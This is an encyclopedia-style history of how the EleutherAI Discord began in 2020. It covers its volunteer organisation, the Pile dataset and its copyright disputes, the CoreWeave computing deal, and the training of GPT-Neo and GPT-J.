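# The founding and first year of the EleutherAI Discord, 2020 to 2021

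## How a joke on another Discord server became EleutherAI

EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute for artificial intelligence, began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat service best known among video game players. A Discord "server" is a group chat space divided into topic channels, whose names are written with a # in front. The volunteers wanted to build a public version of GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI had described in a paper but not released. Most of them were software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five members. The group became a legal entity only in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

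### GPT-3 and who could use it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A good model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The predictions come from a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in that series start out random. During training, a computer runs the network over huge amounts of text and keeps adjusting the numbers to raise the score of the word that actually came next. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model, look inside it, or train it further on other text. Knowing the design is of limited use without that file.

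In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. The design was close to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, and most of the novelty lay in the scale. GPT-3 drew attention for how it picked up tasks. The usual method was to retrain a model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put a few worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that GPT-3 had to continue, without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched or beat systems that other researchers had trained specifically for such questions. GPT-3 still did badly on some reading-comprehension tests and on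 judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. This gave anyone hoping to copy the work a series of smaller models to build first. The first two models that EleutherAI released, at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, match two of these in size.

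OpenAI kept the weights and on 11 June 2020 announced an API, a paid interface through which a customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it would open with a free two-month private beta. OpenAI's stated reasons for the arrangement included income and control over misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted the company's promise to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalization, and its point that nobody can adjust access to an open-source model after its release.

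By 22 September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who found EleutherAI that August, later described himself as "one of the salty people" still waiting for access. Even the people OpenAI admitted could only send text to the model and read its output. To study such a model directly, outsiders would have to train their own network of similar design from the published description, without OpenAI's code or data.

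### Leahy's first replication

Connor Leahy, one of the people who would try, had done something similar before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this to concerns about malicious uses. Leahy, then an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, decided to rebuild the full model.

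The obstacle was computing power, which Leahy got from Google. Google designs its own chips for training neural networks, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and links them in "pods" with fast connections so that one model can spread across hundreds of them. It lent TPUs to researchers for free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), later renamed the TPU Research Cloud (TRC). Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, recalled that the staff asked for no rigorous application or formal qualifications. Whenever he ran short he told them, and "they usually just gave me what I asked for." He twice got a whole pod, the first with 256 processor cores and the second with 512. The second was "preemptible", meaning that Google could take it back at any moment, but Leahy believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

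Leahy spent about 200 hours on the work and €600 to €800 on other cloud costs. Google got some bug reports in return. He was not the only amateur to do so well from the programme. Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model* describes how its author already had 55 separate TPU devices from it when emailing to ask for a pod.

On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already put two smaller models online. A week later he said he had changed his mind, in a post titled "The Hacker Learns to Trust" (Leahy, 2019).

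By then he also knew that the model was poor. OpenAI had helped him to measure it properly, and Leahy (2019), in *Addendum*, published the scores on three standard tests, where lower is better:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million parameters. He still held it back, because he thought somebody might save a good deal of computing by starting from his weights. Releasing it would also undercut the case for caution that he was now making. OpenAI later released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the full model after seeing no significant misuse of the earlier versions.

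Leahy's model scored lower than OpenAI's, though he had at least as much hardware and had followed OpenAI's paper as closely as he could. He had collected his own training text, guessed at settings that the paper left out, and switched to a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory. He blamed the lower scores on differences like these. GPT-3 was likely to be harder to replicate, because it was more than a hundred times larger and OpenAI had again left out details.

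### "This but unironically"

In the summer of 2020, Leahy was spending time on TPU Podcast, a Discord server owned by Shawn Presser, a developer who later compiled the Books3 collection of books for EleutherAI's training data. The server had several channels for discussing text-generating AI. Leo Gao also spent time there, but little evidence survives of who else did.

EleutherAI's *FAQ*, which the group wrote between about October 2020 and January 2021, has the fullest record of what happened. On 3 July 2020 Leahy posted a link to a research paper and proposed to "give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days". Gao answered, "this but unironically".

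The link leads to a paper that Google researchers had put online three days before. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores. The researchers split parts of the network into many "experts" and sent each fragment of text to no more than two of them, so most of the parameters went unused for each fragment and the amount of arithmetic stayed small. Their best model without experts had only 2.3 billion parameters and took six weeks to train on the same number of cores.

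This would understandably excite somebody who had once borrowed a 512-core pod. By simple division, and ignoring memory limits, such a pod could have done the 600-billion-parameter run in about 16 days. But each parameter in a model of this type contributes much less than one in GPT-3, so their parameter counts are not comparable. Within months, EleutherAI wrote in its FAQ that models built from experts "significantly underperform regular models".

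It seems safe to identify the person who replied as Gao. In its first-anniversary blog post, EleutherAI (2021) attributed the same words to a user named "bmk", who addressed them to "@Daj". Comparing the post with the FAQ indicates that bmk was Gao and Daj was Leahy. The FAQ also directed offers of help with the next version of the Pile, the group's training dataset, to @bmk, and named Gao as the person who had led the dataset's development.

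Leahy has told the story several times since. In January 2021 he told VentureBeat that the project began as "something of a joke" on TPU Podcast, a playful suggestion that someone should try to replicate GPT-3. That June, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033* (2021), he recalled some friends chatting about GPT-3 and joking that it would be fun to build one, until one of them took the idea seriously. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, from about 2022, he said he was bored at home during the pandemic when a paper on training big models came out. He made his remark and got the famous reply.

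Every version describes a joke in a chat that somebody chose to take at face value, but the details become less accurate over time. The June 2021 version leaves out the paper, and the later interview describes it as a paper about GPT-3 models, which GShard was not. The message in the FAQ mentions only OpenAI, not GPT-3. GPT-3 may have been the obvious target to everyone in the channel five weeks after the GPT-3 paper, or the group may have settled on it over the next few days. Since every version comes from Leahy or the group he helped to lead, their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The FAQ deserves the most weight because it is early and reproduces the actual words.

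Accounts of the motive differ more. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people took part because they wanted a model this powerful to be open to public use, study and scrutiny. When the Open Source Initiative's interviewer suggested that the aim had been to build an alternative to OpenAI's models, Leahy disagreed and talked instead about independent research and making AI safer. But he also said that the project had started as a hobby for bored hackers, and that the more serious thinking came once it had gone further than anyone expected. The hobby account fits the surviving messages better, at least for the first days. Neither Leahy's post nor Gao's reply mentions whether releasing such a model would be wise, the question that had stopped Leahy a year earlier.

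### A server and a name

The talk soon filled the text-AI channels on Presser's server, so the newcomers opened their own server to avoid disturbing their hosts. They named it LibreAI, from "libre", meaning free in the sense of liberty.

Both 3 July and 7 July 2020 are given as EleutherAI's founding date, but they mark different events. The joke dates from the 3rd. In its anniversary post of 7 July 2021, EleutherAI wrote that the LibreAI server had opened "on this very day one year ago", so the 7th is the right date if "founding" means the opening of the server.

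The group soon replaced the name LibreAI. Members held a vote on a new name, and Leahy announced that it had produced some great suggestions "but not too much voting", and that "we've decided" on EleutherAI, which a user with the handle goolulusaurs had proposed. *Eleutheria* is ancient Greek for liberty, so the new name kept the meaning of the old one. The Greeks also personified liberty as Eleutheria, whom the Romans called Libertas. In its FAQ, EleutherAI traced this figure down to the American Lady Liberty. Leahy's announcement ranked a website and social media accounts as low priorities. The group already had a code repository.

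VentureBeat named Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as the founders, as EleutherAI still does. Leahy made the joke and still had access to a generous number of TPUs from the GPT-2 project, without which the group would have had nothing to train on. According to the FAQ, he also set the group's general direction and its interest in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gao took up the joke and later led the work on the dataset.

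No surviving message shows that Black took part in the exchange of 3 July. By the time of the FAQ, Black was leading the training of the models. To spread a large model over many TPUs, the group had to use Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure and poorly documented Google programming library. In early chat logs included in the anniversary post, Black welcomed one visitor to "the tensorflow mesh wastelands" and complained in capital letters that two functions with almost the same name did different things.

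## How volunteers ran a research group on a chat server

Within a few months, the new server had something like an organisation. In its FAQ, EleutherAI described a flat structure in which each project had a leader and a set of core contributors. Some of their usernames appeared in purple or green, so newcomers could tell whom to ask. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who had arrived that summer, coordinated the projects and ran the documentation. Nobody was paid. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 that the group had no budget and refused donations of money because of the incentives that might come with them. It accepted only labour and computing time.

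### An open server

In October 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote the fullest description of how the server worked, hoping to persuade other research groups to work the same way. Anyone could join the server, and people were members if they considered themselves members. Administrators and moderators had a few private channels, and everyone could use the rest. Some channels were for general discussion, from small talk to technical argument, and others were for particular projects. Conversations often overlapped, but Phang and colleagues thought the chaos was worthwhile because people overheard work they could help with.

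Members worked almost entirely in writing, apart from some regular voice sessions, including reading groups and a casual weekly chat. This let people in distant time zones work on the same problem, and newcomers could search old messages to see how a project had developed. Phang and colleagues also credited the joking tone of Discord with making researchers more willing to share partly supported guesses and failed experiments, which seldom appear in papers.

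Much of this dates from the first year. The FAQ invited anyone to join and contribute, and by October 2020 a page nicknamed "Foomboard" let people watch the group's models train. EleutherAI's *Get Involved*, a help-wanted page apparently from early 2021, directed volunteers to open channels such as #research and #scaling-laws. The voice sessions and the phrase "public-by-default" appear only in the 2022 account, though Phang and colleagues traced the principle of open discussion to the group's beginnings.

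In late 2021 the group began training a 20-billion-parameter model, left the training log public without announcing it, and waited to see who would notice. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom everyone there ignored. More than a week later, 4chan users rediscovered the log, and people started asking about the model.

Phang and colleagues knew of no major lab other than EleutherAI that worked mainly in public. BigScience, a large collaboration that also built a language model, used an invitation-only chat. LAION, a volunteer group best known for its image datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research in private threads and on a second, private server.

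Reading along was much easier than contributing. In early 2021 the group most needed people who could already build deep-learning systems, meaning software that trains large neural networks. It also wanted linguists and mathematicians, but warned that it had "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks". The FAQ asked beginners to lurk, or read without posting, and pointed them to friendlier servers for basic questions.

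### From an idea to an announcement

According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually started when a member read a new paper or ran into a question during other work. That member tried some first experiments alone and, if others were interested, recruited a few of them. Once the group knew what they wanted to do, they could ask for some of EleutherAI's computing power. They might also get their own channel, which doubled as an informal newsletter. People who came to read the updates sometimes stayed to fix a problem. At the end, somebody announced the result to the whole server.

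On 2 January 2021 Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began to replicate AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They soon had a channel, #alphafold. The help-wanted page included a request for biologists to post there or write to Wang, whose handle was Lucidrains. Biologists and chemists joined, and by June the group was big enough to move to its own server, which later grew into OpenBioML, a meeting place for open-source AI and biology. The replication was still unfinished when EleutherAI published its anniversary post in July, but several other projects had formed around it.

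Announcements to everyone also date from the first year. Sid Black announced the group's first language models in March 2021, and Ben Wang announced a larger one, GPT-J, in June and opened a channel for questions about it. Requests for shared computing are harder to trace to that year. The group asked people to lend hardware in its FAQ and on its help-wanted page, but it gave no procedure for borrowing any. Members may have asked in the chat.

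### Who came and who stayed

Ten contributors described their year in the anniversary post. Laurence Golding, a web developer, "was bored and stumbled in here from a Reddit post", then spent a month collecting and processing data and learned how much tedious work goes into a research paper. Shivanshu Purohit, the engineer who had been waiting for access to GPT-3, heard about the group during a paper discussion on another Discord server. He watched without taking part until he began to think the plan "might actually be possible". He also started to take AI safety seriously there, and found his first stable job partly through friends from the server.

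Charles Foster, a research scientist, had lurked on the server since it was called LibreAI and liked the idea of pseudonymous strangers doing research "against all odds". Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, joined in early 2021, thinking "it cannot hurt to stick around". About five months later, Hallahan had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, the group's newer training code, worked on papers and maintained the website. Biderman was in "a depressive funk" when a friend suggested the server, and liked that its members didn't question whether they were qualified to attempt such work.

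Several of these people watched for weeks before contributing, which a closed lab would not have allowed. But they are also the people for whom the arrangement worked. Horace He, another contributor, wrote that many established researchers and undergraduates offered to help, and that those who stayed had nothing in common except an interest in AI research. The post does not include a count of those who left.

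Few people worked on any one project. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that a team of ten had assembled the training dataset. The only dated figure for the whole server is from March 2023, when Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, announced the non-profit. A commenter called the server "intimidatingly huge", with more than 20,000 members, about 3,000 of them online.

### Geese and generated pictures

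A user called Zermelane described the server as "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people would be talking happily about their work, a good test result would come in, and they would banter just as happily about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) was going to take the Earth apart.

In early April 2021 Gao told the server that EleutherAI was "now rebranding as GooseAI". He said its new top priority was GOOSE, the Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine, and that GPT-Neo, which now stood for "Goose Pretrained Transformer with new engine option", was obsolete. He ended the announcement with "Honk!" In February 2022 CoreWeave, the cloud company that lent the group graphics chips (GPUs), and a partner firm gave the name GooseAI to a real commercial service for running language models. EleutherAI took credit for having "memed" it into existence.

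The #art channel started slowly, with members mostly posting obscure German jokes until OpenAI released CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP cannot generate images, so members paired it with a program that could. The program produced an image, CLIP scored it against the user's words, and the computer repeatedly made small changes to the image to raise the score. One picture, for the request "I love when it rains. So cozy", took 500 rounds and almost nine minutes.

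Members also learned to exploit CLIP's training data, which consisted of captioned pictures from the internet. Captions that mention the Unreal Engine, a graphics system for video games, tend to accompany very polished images. A user named jbuster guessed that adding "unreal engine" to a prompt would help, and it improved the pictures a great deal.

Anyone on the server could generate images in the channel #the-faraday-cage. The group had opened it so that people could play with the early language models, mostly to laugh at how bad they were. A member with the handle BoneAmputee later connected an image-making bot, BATbot McHorse, to some of the group's idle GPUs. By July 2021 the bot had made more than 35,000 pictures and handled two surges of visitors, which followed popular posts on Twitter and the forum Hacker News.

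Members also developed VQGAN-CLIP, an image method, in the spring of 2021. They shared it as a notebook that anyone could run or change, but took about a year to write the paper. Katherine Crowson, Biderman and colleagues reported in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) that more than a dozen commercial apps by then offered the method, and that people had used it over 10 million times on a sample of those sites. EleutherAI later put the total at "a billion", though in a sentence mocking how late the paper was.

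### Alignment talk and Gao's post

Members discussed alignment constantly on the server, and the FAQ listed it among the areas most in need of contributors, but the group was slow to publish anything about it. On 2 June 2021, Gao posted *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* on the forum LessWrong. EleutherAI called the post its first contribution to the wider field. Gao wanted to record ideas that members had not yet written down, but warned that the opinions were personal, mostly intuition, and likely to be proved wrong within a year.

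The argument begins with what a model would have to learn to predict text perfectly. For a narrow collection such as Wikipedia, it could rely on patterns among words. If the collection also includes tweets, most of those patterns are different, and the model has to learn a second set. A model that had learned something about the people who write both kinds of text would need only small additions. So the more varied the training data, the more useful it is to model people and the world they describe. Gao compared this to a coin toss. A random-number generator is good enough for predicting heads or tails, but anyone who has to predict a high-resolution video of the toss might do better to simulate the coin.

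Researchers at OpenAI had found that a model's prediction errors shrink at a very regular rate as the computing used to train it grows. This improvement has to stop eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Gao thought it might stop early, while the model was still learning spelling, grammar and the names of small towns. Or the model might run out of such easy material and start learning logic. Training rewards correct grammar far more than correct facts, so the model would learn to reason last, perhaps suddenly and with no visible change in the error rate beforehand.

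If so, researchers would need plans in advance, and Gao proposed several. The most ambitious was to find the model's understanding of human values and use it to guide another AI system. Gao gave this about a 10% chance of working. Other plans had the model imitate careful people or answer only scientific questions. Gao hoped for a system safe enough to help solve the rest of the problem.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, doubted that an extracted set of values would survive heavy use, and cited an image program that fills a whole picture with dogs when told to look for them. A system searching for whatever scores highest on "human values" might find something just as grotesque. Gao had conceded much of this in the post, which included no experiments. Its central step requires both that modelling people be efficient and that training find that solution. Gao thought training probably would, but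 allowed that this type of network might never learn to reason at all.

### Dull work and fading commitment

The group had trouble with work that nobody enjoyed. Leahy, who left in 2022 to start a company, complained that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Volunteers left bugs unfixed and data uncollected. The group had shown signs of this problem in its first year, when it finished its first two language models, by its own account forgot about them, and released them only several months later. During the later training run for a 20-billion-parameter model, volunteers had to keep moving saved copies of the model to another disk before the first one filled up. They forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed.

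Phang and colleagues described a less visible version of the same problem. Volunteers joined a project enthusiastically, then did less and less, and delivered promised work late or never. Because they were unpaid and had not formally joined anything, it was harder to ask them for an explanation than it would be to ask an employee.

Working in public also made it easy for outsiders to publish the group's ideas without credit, and a company lab with more computers could finish an experiment first. Phang and colleagues gave no example of uncredited use, so it is hard to say how often it happened. Members tried to establish credit by writing up findings on the group's blog and citing their own tweets, but this did not always help, and they accepted the risk. Someone might also post an idea that was itself dangerous. The group could think carefully before releasing a model, but it could not vet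 every message in a public chat, so it relied on members' judgement.

In the first year, the pandemic hid much of the difficulty of keeping volunteers committed. EleutherAI admitted in its anniversary post that its founders "didn't exactly have anything better to do", and Golding began a month of data processing out of boredom. Leahy later gave the same explanation, saying that people stuck at home would put up with tedious work, but once they had jobs and a social life again, they did not want to spend their evenings hunting for a bug. The volunteers had also become very employable. Biderman concluded that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills without pay.

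After the group released the 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, many members left. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people with experience in generating images from text. From April to July so little happened that those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. People had come to the server largely to be near others doing research, so as the research moved elsewhere, more of them left, which gave the rest less reason to stay. When Phang and colleagues published their case for open research a few months later, they did not mention the lull, but they did say that the group would have to find ways to reward good work.

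Biderman had offers from other companies but spent that summer planning a recovery. The first task was to restart research on the server, so Biderman opened a channel for a new project on how models change during training, persuaded Crowson and another researcher, Aran Komatsuzaki, to run projects there, and helped contributors find money to work part-time. Stability AI provided much of the support, so the old rule against cash no longer applied. On 2 March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was forming a non-profit research institute and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. It explained that doing such research on top of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most people. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner, long known by the handle AI_WAIFU, would run the institute, and the server would stay open.

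### Volunteers in 2025 and 2026

The Discord server is still open. The institute's staff work there alongside what EleutherAI describes as "a dozen or so regular volunteers and external collaborators", with little distinction between them. *Building the Global Research Community*, EleutherAI's community page in late 2026, lists more than 200 active members a month, a small fraction of the 20,000 accounts of 2023. The group asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe, much as it did in 2020.

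Since 2025, beginners have had another way in. A conversation in the server's #off-topic channel about all the inexperienced people offering to help led to the Summer of Open AI Research, which first ran that August with no budget. EleutherAI wrote that it had expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants, about 70%, were still active at the end. Some carried on for months, and at least four papers got into conference workshops.

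That is a good result for unpaid work, although the event was short and the organisers had already turned most applicants away. They expected more people to drop out next time. For 2026, EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* page describes a five-week programme, still online and coordinated through Discord. Each project now has a named mentor, a list of tasks and an estimate of weekly hours, which range from 6 to 30.

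## Finding compute and data, and training the first models

### How much computing GPT-3 took

EleutherAI's volunteers could estimate from OpenAI's paper how much computing power they needed. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Brown and colleagues used this rule for GPT-3. They left out attention, the step that relates the tokens in a passage to each other, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total.

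OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training such a model would take ten years at a quadrillion operations per second. The group had free TPUs from Google, but VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that the team did not think they could train one in under two years.

### The agreement with CoreWeave

Around the end of 2020, CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers for graphics and machine learning, offered to help. Biderman announced the agreement on the server on 2 January 2021, in a message that EleutherAI reproduced in its anniversary post. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In exchange, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the weights for anyone to use, and distill the model, which means training a smaller, cheaper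 one to imitate it. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman pointed out that the group had planned to publish and distill the model anyway.

CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could use, and Biderman said the company was also keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". The arrangement eventually gave CoreWeave a product, GooseAI, which sold access to the group's 20-billion-parameter model. CoreWeave advertised savings of more than 70% over other services.

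The group had written its existing code for TPUs, so it began writing GPT-NeoX, a new program for GPUs. Leahy, Gao and Black hoped to release a model similar to GPT-3 as soon as August 2021. By July the code could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the hardware. When people asked for a date, Leahy's standard reply was "Every time you ask for ETA, it gets pushed back a week". CoreWeave did not finish its cluster until the second half of the year. According to EleutherAI, members then spent two weeks on trial and error with the unfamiliar network that connected the machines.

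### Building the Pile

OpenAI had published few details about GPT-3's training text and had not released a copy. Most developers of large models relied on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but the group looked briefly at an average sample and was horrified by the quality. It decided to collect its own text and called the result the Pile. The 2021 paper *The Pile*, by Gao, Biderman and colleagues, argued that a mixture of many smaller, better collections would give a model broader knowledge than web pages alone.

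The Pile has 22 parts, 14 of which the group created or extended. It chose some parts to address known weaknesses of large models, such as mathematics, for which it added a collection of problems in arithmetic, algebra and probability. It included books because they contain long, connected passages, and film subtitles for their dialogue. It also included the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, because nothing else in the Pile resembled email.

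To give more weight to the better parts, the group repeated them. One full pass through the Pile includes three passes through Wikipedia but only one through the web pages. These are some of the parts:

| Part | Size (GiB) | Passes | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages from Common Crawl) | 227.12 | 1 | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90.27 | 2 | 14.40% |
| Books3 | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% |
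| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 62.77 | 2 | 10.01% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 56.21 | 2 | 8.96% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 95.16 | 1 | 7.59% |
| English Wikipedia | 6.38 | 3 | 1.53% |
| Enron emails | 0.88 | 2 | 0.14% |

With the repeats, the mixture comes to 1,254 GiB, of which Wikipedia's three passes contribute about 19.

Nobody could read this much text, so the group often used popularity to judge quality. It kept web pages whose Reddit links had a combined score of at least 3, and took code only from GitHub projects with more than 100 "stars", the site's version of a like. For Common Crawl, it went back to the original web pages because the archive's extracted text was full of menus and page footers. It then trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled the ones linked from Reddit. The group divided Common Crawl into 3,679 chunks, but the archive is so large that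 it needed only 22 of them.

The group also rejected the record of debates in the US Congress because it contained a large amount of extremely racist material. It dropped stories from Literotica, an erotic fiction site, partly because of their racial stereotypes, though it had already downloaded and processed them. It left out fan fiction only because other text was easier to get.

Published sizes for the Pile differ mainly because of the units. Gao and colleagues measured it at 825.18 gibibytes (GiB), or about 886 GB. A gibibyte is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte. The "800GB" in the paper's full title is rounded. VentureBeat's figure of 835GB doesn't match the size in either unit and is probably a mistake.

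### Testing the mixture

To find out whether the mixture helped, Gao and colleagues trained three models with the same design and 1.3 billion parameters: one on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They trained each on about 40 GB of text, after removing passages that overlapped with the tests.

On WikiText, a test made from Wikipedia articles, the Pile model had a perplexity of 5.59, compared with 8.27 for the CC-100 model and 11.75 for the raw Common Crawl model. A perplexity of 5.59 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.59 equally likely tokens. The Pile includes Wikipedia, which probably helped its model on this test. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the Pile and CC-100 models practically tied, with 50.1% and 49.7% correct.

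The group also tested the models on text from the Pile that it had kept out of training. It measured the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text with the help of the model's predictions. This allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The formula is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

where the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Lower is better. The Pile model scored 0.94, raw Common Crawl 1.13 and CC-100 1.33. Gao and colleagues suspected that CC-100 came last because its filter had discarded text that was too unlike Wikipedia, or too similar to it.

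A model should do well on the kinds of text it was trained on, so the Pile model's win proves little by itself. Its results against the largest GPT-3 are more striking, because it had less than a hundredth as many parameters. It predicted computer code about as well (both scored 0.56, and lower is better), biomedical papers slightly better (0.63 against 0.65) and mathematics problems much better (1.52 against 2.02). GPT-3 was far better on ordinary web text, scoring 0.62 against the Pile model's 0.99. For specialised subjects, then, the right training text could make up for a model's much smaller size, at least when the task was only to predict more text of the same kind.

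Later work supported the choice. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compared training datasets using models of 1.3 billion parameters and concluded that varied, high-quality text improved performance on tasks the models had seen no examples of.

### Books3 and the Common Pile

Shawn Presser, whose Discord server had hosted the original joke, compiled Books3 from the contents of Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. Gao and colleagues named Bibliotik in their paper, following their policy of documenting questionable material instead of removing all of it. In a table of permissions, they marked Books3 as publicly available but lacking the authors' consent. They wrote that their use of it followed the host's terms of service, but called this "somewhat misleading" because the host had no right to post the books. Biderman, Kieran Bicheno and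 Gao published a longer description of the whole dataset, *Datasheet for the Pile*, in 2022.

The group believed that US copyright law allowed all this as fair use, because its purpose was non-commercial and, it argued, the processed text was useless as a replacement for the original works. The second point justifies training a model on books better than it justifies distributing copies, since anyone who downloaded the Pile could read the books in it. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that distributing such data might break the law even where training on it did not, and complained that other researchers rarely discussed the problem.

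In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used copyright notices to get Books3 taken offline. EleutherAI began to remove disputed parts of the Pile, and by 2024 the whole dataset had disappeared from its original site. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for training its models on pirated books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, though the settlement covered books from two other pirate libraries, not Books3. People also complained that EleutherAI had copied subtitles from tens of thousands of YouTube videos, which YouTube said broke its terms of service. As of 2026, copies of the original Pile still circulate on file-sharing services.

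In June 2025 EleutherAI released a replacement, the Common Pile, with partners including the Library of Congress and the AI companies Hugging Face and Poolside. It contains about 8 terabytes of text, nine times as much as the original, all of it in the public domain or under licences that permit its use. Checking and labelling the sources by hand took a long time. The models that the partners trained on it performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta had released two years earlier, but could not compete with the best models of 2025.

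### GPT-Neo

While other members collected text in 2020, Black and a few colleagues worked on GPT-Neo, the TPU code. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes, far more than one chip can hold, so the code had to split the network across many chips. It also had to give different groups of chips different text to process. According to an early project page, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo*, the Mesh TensorFlow library could do both at once. The programmer names each dimension of the network's tables of numbers, then specifies which dimensions to split across the rows and columns of a grid of chips.

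It was an unpleasant way to work, because of both the poor documentation and the bugs. Gao once hit a crash that happened with only one particular installation of Python, and stopped it by moving a line that loaded another library to the top of the program.

Once the Pile was ready, the group trained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It regarded them as practice for something much larger and cared more about fixing the code than publishing them. On 21 March 2021, Black announced that the group had "(finally)" released the weights. Members recalled that the models had sat forgotten for several months, but that is hard to fit between the Pile's publication around New Year and the March release. The larger model alone would have needed about a month of training at the speed the group later reported for a 256-core pod. Either the training started before the Pile was published, or the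 delay was shorter than members remembered.

They were also surprised that anyone wanted what they called "small models". By July people had downloaded the models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, and *WIRED* had run an article by Will Knight titled "This AI Can Generate Convincing Text—and Anyone Can Use It". The models were weaker than OpenAI's. The 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 62.2% on the LAMBADA benchmark, against 67.1% for the GPT-3 model of the same size, even though EleutherAI had used about 40% more compute to train it.

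### GPT-J

By spring 2021 the group had spare TPUs and was still waiting for GPUs. JAX, a newer Google library for numerical computing, had become a practical alternative to TensorFlow. Komatsuzaki proposed using JAX to train a larger model and chose the model's design. Ben Wang wrote the code. Training took about five weeks on a 256-core TPU pod.

The new code was much faster. It processed 151,000 tokens a second with a 6-billion-parameter model, slightly more than the old code had processed on the same hardware with a model less than half the size. Some of the speedup came from a change to the network. In GPT-3, each layer does its attention step and then passes the result to a second block of calculations. GPT-J does both at once, so the chips spend less time exchanging data. EleutherAI later retired its Mesh TensorFlow code, and its *Training LLMs* page recommends GPT-NeoX instead.

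Komatsuzaki's announcement of GPT-J is dated 4 June 2021, though accounts of the release date differ slightly. The model's documentation, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, includes these scores, with higher being better:

| Test | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 62.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 56.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
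| HellaSwag (the most sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 73.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

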